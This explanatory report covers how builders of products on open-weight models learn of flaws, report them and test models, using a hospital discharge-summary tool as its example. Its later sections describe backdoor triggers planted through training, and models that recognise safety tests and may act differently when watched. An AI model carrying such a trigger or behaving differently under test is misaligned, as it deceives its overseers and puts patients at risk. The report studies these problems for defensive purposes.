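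Finding a fault doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a publicly known weakness in an earlier DeepSeek model remained in V4 Pro. Even if a releaser corrects a fault in its next model, the copies of the earlier model that people have already downloaded still contain it.

Open-weight models did not do well compared with closed ones in Gray Swan's reward-hacking test. This is weak evidence against the argument that wide inspection makes models much safer, because OpenAI and Anthropic probably spend far more on safety training than most releasers of open weights, which could easily outweigh any benefit from inspection. A fairer test would track similar open and closed models from the same developer and count how many faults outsiders found and how many the developer corrected.

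#### Famous models get most of the attention

Gray Swan has reports on 78 models, many of them closed, and Arena ranked 15, while Hugging Face hosts millions. Most of those millions are obscure, and many builders start from the same few families, so the low coverage is less of a problem than it seems. But builders often use a small or fine-tuned version, or a volunteer's four-bit copy, and results from testing the family's largest model may not apply to any of these.

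Testers would also struggle to choose models by how much companies rely on them. A House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. Testers can easily see which model tops a benchmark or makes the news, so they test that one.

#### Most tests are about dramatic misuse

All four CAISI reports described above cover cyberattacks, as do SaferAI's tests and Arena's ranking. This focus makes sense because a model that helps someone attack a hospital's network could do far more harm than one that writes a careless summary. Misuse tests also apply to many products, because a model that assists an attacker will probably do so in any product built on it.

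Some testers do look at ordinary use. The government institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested how agents leak sensitive data when nobody is attacking them. An agent may misjudge how private something is or who will read it (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026). The hospital tool, for example, could include a patient's psychiatric history in a summary for a physiotherapist who doesn't need it. The institutes also note that human and automated graders can disagree about such cases, which makes them harder to score than a simple refusal.

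Gray Swan's tracker also covers some everyday faults, including bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A sycophantic model might accept a doctor's mistaken belief that a patient has stopped taking a drug, even though the patient's record shows otherwise.

#### Specialist fields get the least

None of these government reports, contests or rankings measures how often a model omits a medicine from a discharge summary or misreads a clause in a loan agreement. To test discharge summaries properly, an outside group would need real patient records or realistic substitutes, and pharmacists to grade hundreds of drafts. Privacy law limits access to the records, and pharmacists are expensive. The result would also apply to only one task, so a group with a limited budget can help more builders by testing refusals.

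Academic researchers have tested open-weight models on medical questions, but the studies of fine-tuning and quantization described earlier mostly used models with eight billion weights or fewer. By the time someone repeats those studies on a newer, larger model, the hospital company may already have switched to its successor.

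## How does a builder learn of a flaw found after release?

Suppose the hospital tool has been on sale for six months when a university pharmacist tests the downloaded model it is built on. In 2% of the summaries that should mention hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug, the model writes hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The company would want to know within days, but neither the pharmacist nor the model's releaser knows that the company exists.

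Ordinary software has the same problem, since anyone can download a free code library without telling its authors. Software companies still hear about most serious flaws, because they can learn of them even when the authors don't know who is using the library.

| Step | Ordinary software | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a flaw | Usually a defect that others can reproduce | Often a tendency with a rate |
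| The finder reports it | To the supplier, or to a coordinator if the supplier is silent | To the releaser, if it has a contact point |
| The public hears of it | A numbered record lists the affected versions | A paper, a blog post or nothing |
| Someone corrects it | A patch changes a few lines of code | A new model may behave differently in other ways too |
| The builder acts | Its software matches the record against a list of components | Someone at the company has to notice |

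### How news of a software flaw travels

The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known security flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the supplier usually gets the first chance to assign the number. If the flaw is already public and the supplier doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to another organisation. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, and should identify the corrected versions. Suppliers that assign numbers must also publish their notices on a page anyone can read without logging in.

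A flaw in code that several products share gets one number. A company with a list of its product's components can therefore check the list against new records automatically, and learn of a flaw in a library even if the library's developers have never heard of the company.

Participants at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July said AI tools were finding so many flaws that the people who check and correct them were under growing pressure. Users also ignore notices. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites research in which Java developers largely disregarded warnings that parts of a library were being phased out.

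### Reporting a flaw in a model

The pharmacist first needs a way to report the flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for ways to report flaws to 264 AI vendors and found no public channel at 36% of them. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI issues in their policies, so even a vendor with a channel may expect reports about its website's security rather than about drug names. The sample covers AI vendors in general. Volunteers who upload quantized copies may offer only the discussion tab on the model's page.

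The pharmacist also has to decide whether to warn the releaser privately before publishing. In ordinary security work, a private warning gives the supplier time to prepare a patch before attackers learn of the flaw. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit tester, keeps this practice for security vulnerabilities and normally delays publication by no more than 60 days (updated August 2026). For flaws in behaviour, Transluce decides case by case, considering whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether public knowledge would help people choose safer products.

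By those criteria, the pharmacist should probably publish at once. An attacker would gain little from knowing that a model confuses two drugs, and each week of delay leaves patients at risk.

Deciding whether to publish a flaw is harder when it helps people misuse the model, because a private warning can't lead to a patch for copies already downloaded. Transluce may withhold dangerous details for this reason. FAR.AI, where Struppek and colleagues work, tells developers about weaknesses they can patch and shares unpatchable ones with the wider community so that companies using the model can protect themselves. A finder can publish how often an attack works without publishing the attack, as a releaser can with its own red-teaming results.

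### Why most model flaws get no number

The pharmacist's finding would not qualify for a CVE number, because a vulnerability has to affect security, for example by giving an attacker access to data, and a model can confuse two drugs without any attacker being involved. The CVE programme's rules don't exclude AI, and they forbid refusing a number solely because of the type of technology.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that even most attacks on models should not get their own CVE numbers. NVIDIA's reason is that CVE numbers are for discrete weaknesses that someone can fix, whereas bias, memorised data and susceptibility to hostile prompts are statistical properties of models in general. NVIDIA therefore sees no use in numbering such a problem in one model, and thinks the application around the model should contain it. It allows one possible exception,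 for a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training to plant a backdoor.

NVIDIA is right that the hospital company can't patch a statistical tendency, but tendencies differ between models. If one model confuses the two drugs in 2% of relevant summaries and another in 0.1%, a notice about the first would give builders specific information they could act on. NVIDIA also releases open-weight models, so it has an interest in treating such problems as the application builder's responsibility.

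Much of a software notice would work for models, including the public page, the unique reference, the exact version tested and the instructions for repeating the test. The list of affected versions would be harder to adapt. A software library either contains the faulty code or doesn't, but fine-tuning a model on doctors' summaries might cut the 2% failure rate to almost nothing or double it. The hospital company can learn from a notice about the original model what to test for, but not how often its own copy fails.

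### Reporting schemes for AI

In March 2025, 34 researchers proposed a reporting system for AI flaws, which Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Finders would fill in a standard report that names the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and, for faulty outputs, states how often they occur. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, and would pay rewards for a wider range of flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, since a flaw in one model often exists in others.

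The frequency figure would solve part of the problem with software-style notices. The promise not to sue matters less for a model under an MIT licence, which already lets anyone run and test it. The coordination centre comes closest to what the hospital company needs, but it could contact only the companies it knew about. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that products often contain models without the public knowing, which makes it hard to list everyone who should receive a report.

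*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing reporting schemes and presents a form built to connect them. Four of the schemes cover only the systems of the company that runs them, and the other eight cover any developer's. Their forms have between seven and 53 fields. Nine schemes have some way to make reports public, and eight share reports with other organisations.

FLARE-AI requires only six answers, though a finder can give up to about 30. It then produces a report that software can read, and can send it to the developers, security agencies and incident databases the finder chooses. The pharmacist could use it to report the drug-name flaw before anyone was hurt, because the form accepts hazards as well as incidents.

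The report still might not reach the hospital company. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so builders have no complete list to search and depend on what whoever receives each report publishes. Longpre and colleagues don't address flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which they leave to future work. They also consulted mainly North American and European organisations. The seven AI developers on their list include Meta, Google and Hugging Face but not Alibaba or DeepSeek, although many builders now start from Chinese models.

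### When a corrected version arrives

Suppose the report reaches the releaser, and three months later the releaser publishes a new version that confuses the two drugs half as often. The company would need about 2,300 summaries involving hydralazine from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% at the usual level of statistical significance.

The new version may also do worse at something else, because the releaser has retrained the weights that the model uses for every task. Imagine that the tool writes 10,000 summaries a month, 500 of them for patients on hydralazine:

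| Errors per month | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Hydralazine confused with hydroxyzine | 10 (2% of 500) | 5 (1% of 500) |
| A medicine left out | 50 (0.5% of 10,000) | 60 (0.6% of 10,000) |
| Total | 60 | 65 |

The releaser could truthfully announce that it had fixed the flaw, yet the hospitals would see more errors. The company might do better to keep the old version and add a simple program that checks the drug names in each draft against the record.

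Builders rarely change models. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 323 open-source projects and found that models changed between consecutive releases in 406 of 2,814 cases, about a third as often as libraries. Projects tended to add models without removing old ones, sometimes just to check an existing model's performance. A medical company may manage its models more carefully, but an old model with a known flaw could easily remain in a forgotten part of a product.

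### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A company that hosts a closed model can correct it for every customer at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, releasers of open weights can't guarantee that users will adopt an update, and deleting a model from a platform keeps many casual users from getting it but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

Warnings on the platform don't stop developers from using flagged models either. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, mostly for files that could run malicious code or for hidden backdoors. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in more than 5,000 code repositories. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned descendants. The researchers saw no sign that developers verified where a model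 came from in the recurring patterns of code that loaded these models.

Some developers may have written their code before the warning appeared, and a mention in code doesn't prove that anyone still runs it. But these warnings were unusually clear, with a named model and a public database entry. A blog post about confused drug names would probably reach even fewer builders.

#### Stable Diffusion 1.5

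The best-known attempt to withdraw an open-weight model involved the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway created it in 2022, and another company, Stability AI, paid for the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion images and captions.

On 20 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published evidence that the index included child sexual abuse material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how he compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find more. According to 404 Media, he found over 3,000 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed about a third of them. The researchers never viewed the images, and they reported their findings to child-protection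 organisations in the US and Canada, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

Thiel could discover this only because the index was public. Nobody outside the releaser could run the same check on most of today's popular models.

The organisation behind LAION withdrew the index at once. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel had publicly urged platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion. But Runway did not remove version 1.5 from Hugging Face until the end of August 2024, eight months later and days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that people had downloaded it more than six million times in the month before its removal.

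Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A builder who read only that explanation would have thought the model was merely old. A user on another model's Hugging Face page warned that Runway's version was gone and told others to use something else, but gave no reason (muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*).

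Civitai, another model-sharing site, still offered version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it didn't know what data version 1.5 had been trained on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that by May 2025, version 1.5 was again one of the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face. The two together had five million downloads a month. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described version 1.5 as still circulating widely.

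A safer successor hadn't displaced it either. In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0, trained on data with much of the sexual content filtered out. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for three sexual terms returned at least 179,345 results associated with the 1.x models but only 128 with the 2.x models. The filter seems to have worked, but people who wanted sexual images kept using the older models. Version 2.0 wasn't a response to Thiel's discovery, which came a year later, but it shows how little a releaser can do about users who prefer the flawed version.

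### What the hospital company can do now

The company can start by pinning its model, which means fixing the product to one exact version. It should record the model's revision number on Hugging Face and a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) for each file, and keep its own copy of the model. A product that fetched Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway's page every time it started would have stopped working when Runway deleted the page.

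A pinned model never improves by itself, so one named employee should regularly check a short list of sources.

| Source | What the company might learn there |
|---|---|
| The releaser's model page and its newer model cards | Corrections, withdrawals, and faults that the releaser says a later version fixes |
| The page of whoever quantized the copy | Mistakes in the conversion |
| CVE records | Security flaws in the software that loads and runs the model |
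| The AI Incident Database and AVID, a database of AI failures | Harm or faults in other products built on the model |
| Outside testers such as CAISI and Gray Swan | New results for the same family of models |
| The hospitals | Errors in real summaries |

The hospitals are probably the best source for a flaw like the drug-name one, as long as doctors have an easy way to report a bad draft. Unlike the releaser, the company also knows who its customers are. If it records which hospital runs which version, it can warn all of them the same day.

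The builder should plan how to replace the model before it needs to. It should keep its test records and old results, have a second model that has passed the same tests, and decide in advance the error rate at which it would switch off a function. It could then switch off the interaction warnings while the drafting continues, or the reverse. If both have to stop, doctors will need to write discharge summaries themselves for a while, so each hospital should keep a working procedure for this.

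## Can builders test the model themselves?

A company that downloads a model can test it in ways that a customer of a hosted model can't. The file stays the same until the company replaces it, so a result from March still applies in November. The company can repeat each test as often as its hardware allows, and it can use real patient records without sending them to anyone. Unlike any outside tester, it can also test the exact product it sells, with its own fine-tuning, four-bit weights, instructions and connection to the record system.

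Customers of a hosted model have less control over what they are testing. Providers may run the same model at different precisions or accept inputs of different lengths, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies. Answers can vary even when the tester sets the randomness to zero, partly because the provider processes several requests together.

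But a company that runs the model itself can set it up badly. A software bug or a mistake in formatting the conversation can make the model perform worse without producing an error message. The International Network advises testers to first check that their scores roughly match the releaser's published scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

With the weights, the company can also study what happens inside the model. As the model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a small classifier to recognise patterns in them. The hospital company might look for a pattern that tends to appear just before the model leaves out a medicine, and have the tool warn the doctor when that pattern appears. This is research work, though, and a small company may have nobody who can do it.

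### Planning a sound test

The company should first define each error it will count, before anyone sees a result. "Omits a medicine", for example, leaves it unclear whether to count a draft that lists a blood thinner without its dose, or under a brand name that the family doctor doesn't know. The company should also count each kind of error separately. If it counts missing drugs and missing doses together, it can't tell later which problem a change has fixed.

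Next the company needs test cases. It can start with public test sets, but it should write down what each one measures and how that relates to the product. A high score on HealthBench, for example, is only indirect evidence that a model writes good discharge summaries. For direct evidence, the company needs to test the model on old patient records in the format the hospital's system will supply.

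Staff then divide the records into three sets. They try things out on two to five records, improve the instructions on a larger tuning set, and leave the final set alone until they have finished. If they kept adjusting the instructions until the tool made no errors on any record, it would suit those records but might do worse on the next patient. The International Network regards this as one of the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests 70–80% of the cases for tuning and the rest for the final test as a starting point, but a company with a very large collection can tune on a much smaller share.

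A short trial run shows whether the software works. In the full run, the model should write several drafts of each summary, because it may include a medicine in one draft and omit it in the next. The company keeps every draft with the model's version, settings and instructions, and reports the error rate with a margin of uncertainty. Someone also has to read a good number of the drafts, because an average won't show that the model misunderstood one hospital's abbreviation for "stopped".

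### Free tools and shared test sets

The software for this testing is free. The International Network recommends Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both send test cases to the model, handle errors, record the results and include many public test sets. In June 2026 UK AISI also released parts of the Inspect-based research software it uses for its own evaluations.

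Free guidance is also improving, although much of it is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft from January 2026, lists companies that deploy AI among its main readers. NIST suggests that automated tests may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. In February NIST published a statistical method that often measures the uncertainty in a model's score more precisely than current techniques. It demonstrated the method on 22 leading models and three public test sets.

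The hospital company will probably have to build its own test, because public test sets don't measure omissions from its hospitals' records. The International Network's guide doesn't cover how to build a test, nor does it cover red-teaming, tests of agents or the interpretation of results. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's own aims, which is closer to what the company needs.

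NIST's new evaluation programme keeps its data hidden and tests models in a closed environment to stop releasers from training on the questions (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme starts with image analysis, so it can't yet test how models handle patient records written as text.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the company wants to show that its tool omits a current medicine from fewer than one draft in 10,000. It tests the tool on n records and finds no omissions. A tool with a higher omission rate could also produce that result by chance.

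If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one draft is correct is 1 − p. The chance that n independent drafts are all correct is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The company can look for the failure rate at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

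p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n drafts without failures would have less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 drafts with no omissions.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Review time at two minutes each |
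|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |

Drug companies face the same problem when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, calls the rule of three the standard way to set an upper limit on the risk, in line with regulatory requirements.

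By this rule, small tests are much more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. If the tool omits a medicine from one draft in 200, the company has a 95% chance of finding at least one omission by reviewing 600 records, which takes 20 hours. Finding no omissions in those records would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 200.

#### A good tool can fail the test

Even a tool that meets the target will often fail to produce 30,000 drafts without an omission. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of succeeding. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 585,000.

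The company can allow for this by planning a larger test. With one omission, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so the company needs about 47,400 drafts to reach the same target. With two, it needs about 63,000. It has to choose the number in advance, because starting with 30,000 and adding more after each omission gives a bad tool several chances to pass.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble future use. Ten drafts from the same record don't count as ten trials, because a confusing record may cause the same mistake every time. Results from 30,000 records at one hospital are weak evidence of how the model will perform at a hospital that writes its notes differently.

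#### Patient groups, languages and new versions

Even if the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, the rate for patients on dialysis could be much higher. The rule of three applies to each group separately, so if the company wants the same assurance for ten groups of patients, it needs 300,000 clean drafts and 10,000 hours of review. If it sells the tool in three languages and wants the assurance for every group in each language, it needs 900,000 clean drafts and 30,000 hours.

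With so many groups, some may pass by luck. If the true failure rate in each of ten groups were exactly 1 in 10,000, each group would have a 5% chance of producing 30,000 clean drafts, and the chance that at least one group would do so would be 40%. To reduce that 40% to about 5%, the company would need about 53,000 clean drafts per group.

Test results can change when the company adopts a new version of the model, fine-tunes it further or quantizes it differently, as earlier studies of refusals and medical questions found. Running the full test four times a year, at 30,000 hours each time, would take about 70 full-time pharmacists.

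Enough suitable records may not exist. A hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year, 1% of them on dialysis, produces 200 suitable records. The company would need a year's records from 150 such hospitals, and many of those records would come from repeat visits by the same patients.

No company will do all of this for a discharge-summary tool. A company could instead accept a bound of 1 in 1,000 for each of the 30 combinations of group and language, which would take 90,000 drafts and 3,000 hours. Or it could test only the two or three groups for whom an omission is most dangerous.

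#### Errors in the grading

These figures assume that the pharmacists notice every omission. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding no side effects doesn't show that a treatment is safe, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If pharmacists catch only 80% of omissions, 30,000 apparently clean drafts give an upper bound of 1 in 8,000 on the omission rate, and the company needs 37,500 such drafts to reach its target. Two minutes is also a short time to compare a draft with a long record. At ten minutes per draft, reviewing the original 30,000 would take 5,000 hours.

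An AI grader could do most of the reading. If it checks all 30,000 drafts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, pharmacists will have about 300 drafts to look at, which takes ten hours at the faster pace. It is harder to know what the grader misses. The International Network recommends comparing the grader's judgements with human ones on a representative sample, but if omissions are very rare, such a sample will contain almost none.

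The company can create test errors by deleting one medicine from each of 300 correct drafts. If the grader catches all 300, the rule of three puts its miss rate for such errors below about 1%. Real omissions may be harder to spot than planted ones, particularly if the grader and the tool are based on the same model and misread the same abbreviations.

An ordinary program can detect some errors better than any model. If the hospital keeps current medicines in a structured list, a program can check that each name on the list appears in the draft. The company could also build this program into the product to catch omissions before a doctor sees them. The remaining risk is in what the program can't check, such as a medicine that appears only in a scanned letter.

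### The price of the computing

The hospital tool's four-bit model runs on one desktop graphics card, which the company needs anyway to develop the product. If the model writes one draft every 30 seconds, 30,000 drafts take 250 hours, or a little over ten days. A card that draws 500 watts would use 125 kilowatt-hours in that time, which costs about $25 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The largest models need far more memory. At four bits per weight, the biggest Chinese releases of 2026 take up about 377 to 1,390 gigabytes. Storing the weights alone requires five to 18 data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes each, without leaving room for the patient record. If each card rented for $3 an hour, 18 cards running for 250 hours would cost $13,500.

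That figure assumes that the cards handle one draft at a time, which wastes most of their capacity. Hosted prices give a better idea of what efficient use would cost. GLM-5.2, a model far too large for a single desktop card, has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, according to 凤凰网. With records of 5,000 tokens and drafts of 500, the test involves 150 million tokens of input and 15 million of output. Even if input cost as much as output, which is unusual, the bill would be about $726. Another 5,000 tokens of written reasoning per draft would raise it to about $1,400.

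By comparison, 1,000 hours of a pharmacist's time at $60 an hour costs $60,000. The wage, the rental price and the speed are all assumptions, but checking the drafts would cost much more than producing them even if any one of these were far off. Cheaper computing will therefore save the hospital company little unless it also makes grading cheaper.

### What is known about companies' capacity

There is little public evidence on how many people builders assign to testing or how much they spend on it. Mozilla's survey measured how many developers use open models in production, but that doesn't show what they tested first. The start-up in Tang and colleagues' interviews tested thoroughly only for paying customers, which suggests that companies test more when somebody pays for it.

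The International Network expects that even specialist independent testers will often have tight budgets. It leaves open which steps they should do first when they can't do everything, and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A ten-person company that makes hospital software is unlikely to have more time for testing than an organisation that only does testing, so many builders probably rely on a few benchmarks and some manual checks. This is a guess, but a survey of builders' testing budgets would be fairly easy to do.

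### What more testing can't settle

#### Training data

Records written after the model's release can't have been in its training data, but testing the model on them won't show how much to trust the scores in the model card.

Tests also give only indirect evidence of what else was in the data. If official advice on a drug changed recently, the company can check whether the model gives the old advice or the new. It can't check every drug this way, and a correct answer doesn't rule out outdated text in the data. No test of the model's summaries would show whether the releaser trained it on pirated books.

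#### Rare triggers

Some faults appear only in response to a particular input. An attacker may have planted a backdoor, for example by training the model to leave out blood thinners whenever a record contains a certain phrase. Other triggers are accidental, such as an unusual character in a scanned letter.

If the trigger occurs in one record in a million, a test on 30,000 records has only about a 3% chance of including it. A phrase that the attacker invented would never occur in old records. The rule of three still holds for records like those in the test, but not for inputs that someone chooses in order to set off the trigger.

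In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that a long supply chain gives more people a chance to plant such behaviour. The company can reduce its risk by making its own four-bit copy, but this doesn't help if the releaser's own data contained the trigger.

#### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is based on tests of leading models before their release. In one of these tests, according to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated. In the full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening,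 some faster than they had expected.

Open-weight models also recognize safety tests, to varying degrees. Neo Research, a testing laboratory in Singapore, gave several Chinese models an adapted version of an Anthropic test in which a fictional scenario threatens the model's goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness and GLM 5.1 scored 39%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months before, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, warned that developers' own tests might therefore not reflect how a model behaves once people use it.

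The figures depend heavily on the test. *SayDo* (2026) gave models dangerous tasks that involved controlling a robot and checked their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed suspicion in 39% of 660 episodes and Kimi K3 in 13%. DeepSeek's rate ranged from 9% to 61% across six sets of 110 episodes. Including hedged suspicions raised the overall rates only slightly, to 42% and 16%. A builder therefore can't take a rate from one of these studies and apply it to another product.

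The International Network cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and that measuring this is still a research problem. Access to the model's activations helps detect such recognition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used activations to audit Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

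But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A hospital supplier is unlikely to produce that estimate if a company with its own interpretability researchers hasn't published one for its model.

The problem is probably smaller for the hospital tool than for an agent that might resist a shutdown. A real record in the product's usual format gives the model few signs of a test, and there is no obvious reason why treating a record as a test would make it list more medicines. The company can check this easily by running the same records twice, once as usual and once with a line announcing a test. If the omission rate changes, the company has a reason to trust its other results less. If the rate stays the same, some doubt remains, because the model may have treated both runs as tests.

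### The tools that are still missing

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Their broad definition of tampering includes fine-tuning, pruning (removing weights) and other changes to a released model. Five of the missing tools would be directly useful to a builder.

| Missing tool | Where the research stands | What it would do for the hospital company |
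|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of a model after changes | Two recent toolkits cover some kinds of change, but none covers the full range | Show how easily fine-tuning or quantization upsets the model's safety training |
| A way to test thousands of models | Testing is too expensive, and new models arrive constantly | Provide results for a volunteer's four-bit copy |
| Ancestry tracing across a whole platform | Comparing two models is cheap, but a full survey would take millions of comparisons | Reveal parent models that a card leaves out |
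| Durable watermarks, which identify a model | Fine-tuning, quantization and merging can erase them | Confirm which model a file came from |
| Proof of training | The cryptography is far too expensive for large models | Confirm that the releaser kept certain data out |

The last tool could eventually let builders verify claims about training data. A releaser would publish a cryptographic proof that it had trained the model by a stated process, without revealing the data. The hospital company could then check that the releaser had excluded a particular set of drug questions. Casper and colleagues doubt that such proofs will be useful for safety beyond a few niche applications, even if researchers can make them affordable.

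Tools for testing a changed model seem closer. A tester has to choose the training data, method, number of steps and learning rate, and a model that withstands one combination may fail under another. Nobody yet knows which combinations are worth testing. Hostile fine-tuning has repeatedly undone a model's safeguards within dozens of training steps, even when developers had used methods designed to resist it. In independent tests, the best of these methods have held for only several hundred steps. Even resisting thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars more.

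Releasers publish little that would fill these gaps. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most popular language model families released in 2025. The documentation for six families mentioned filtering the training data for safety, and only gpt-oss came with tests of deliberately modified versions. None of the documentation mentioned tracing methods or a staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access before publishing the weights. Releasers may have taken steps they didn't document. Thinking Machines has since reported a fine-tuning study of Inkling.

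The list is mostly about people who change a model to misuse it. It deliberately excludes problems that open and closed models share, including how to test a model rigorously through its outputs alone. The 16 problems therefore don't include the hospital company's most expensive one, which is grading thousands of summaries accurately without thousands of hours of pharmacists' time.

### Who can afford to test?

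#### A small company

A company with ten employees has time to review about 3,000 drafts, which takes 100 hours. If it finds no omissions, this indicates an overall omission rate below about 1 in 1,000. The company can also reject a clearly unsuitable model within days, compare its fine-tuned copy with the original, and build an automatic check for missing medicines.

The company can't show that failures are rarer than that, or get a useful bound on the failure rate for every group of patients. It also can't sensibly test whether the model helps people make weapons, since that requires specialists and dangerous material.

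The company could gather more evidence by running the tool alongside the hospital's usual process, with doctors still writing their own summaries and comparing them with the drafts. No patient would depend on the tool, and at 10,000 patients a month, three months would produce 30,000 comparisons. Busy doctors will miss some omissions, so the company should have pharmacists recheck a sample.

#### A large company

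A supplier with several hundred hospital customers could afford the 30,000 drafts, an AI grader and pharmacists to check the grader's work. It could also collect enough records to test some of the rarer groups, if the hospitals and privacy law allowed it. It might employ someone who can study the model's activations.

For this company, a target of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for one or two well-defined errors, but not for every error in every group and language after every update. The company would also be no more able than a small one to find out what was in the training data or to find an attacker's secret phrase.

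#### A group that shares the work

Sharing is most useful if the companies share answers as well as records. Suppose pharmacists read 30,000 records and list the correct medicines for each. At ten minutes per record, this takes 5,000 hours, or 250 hours per company if 20 companies split the work. A program can then compare any company's drafts with these answers, so repeating the test after an update takes almost no extra review.

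A single company that had pharmacists read 30,000 drafts four times a year, at two minutes per draft, would need 4,000 hours of their time. The shared list takes about 250 hours per company, even though the pharmacists spend ten minutes on each record.

Someone would have to keep the records and answers secret, as NIST does with its hidden data, to protect patients and to stop releasers from training on them. Companies that took the test often could still learn to do well on those records, so the group would have to replace some of them regularly. Each company would also have to test its own connection to each hospital's record system, because a shared test can't detect that one hospital's software sends only the ward list.

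Sharing is the only one of the three arrangements that lets a small company realistically test for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000. It works best for errors that a program can count. A person would still have to read the output to catch a misleading sentence about a patient's prognosis.

### Which disclosures would save the most work?

Releasers would help builders most by disclosing where the model's failures concentrate. Suppose the releaser has found that the model omits facts almost only from very long documents, and 5% of the hospital's records are that long. To keep the overall omission rate below 1 in 10,000, the company needs a rate below 1 in 500 among the long records, because 5% of 1 in 500 is 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, it would have to check 1,500 drafts from long records and find no omissions, instead of 30,000 drafts, which would reduce review time from 1,000 hours to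 50.

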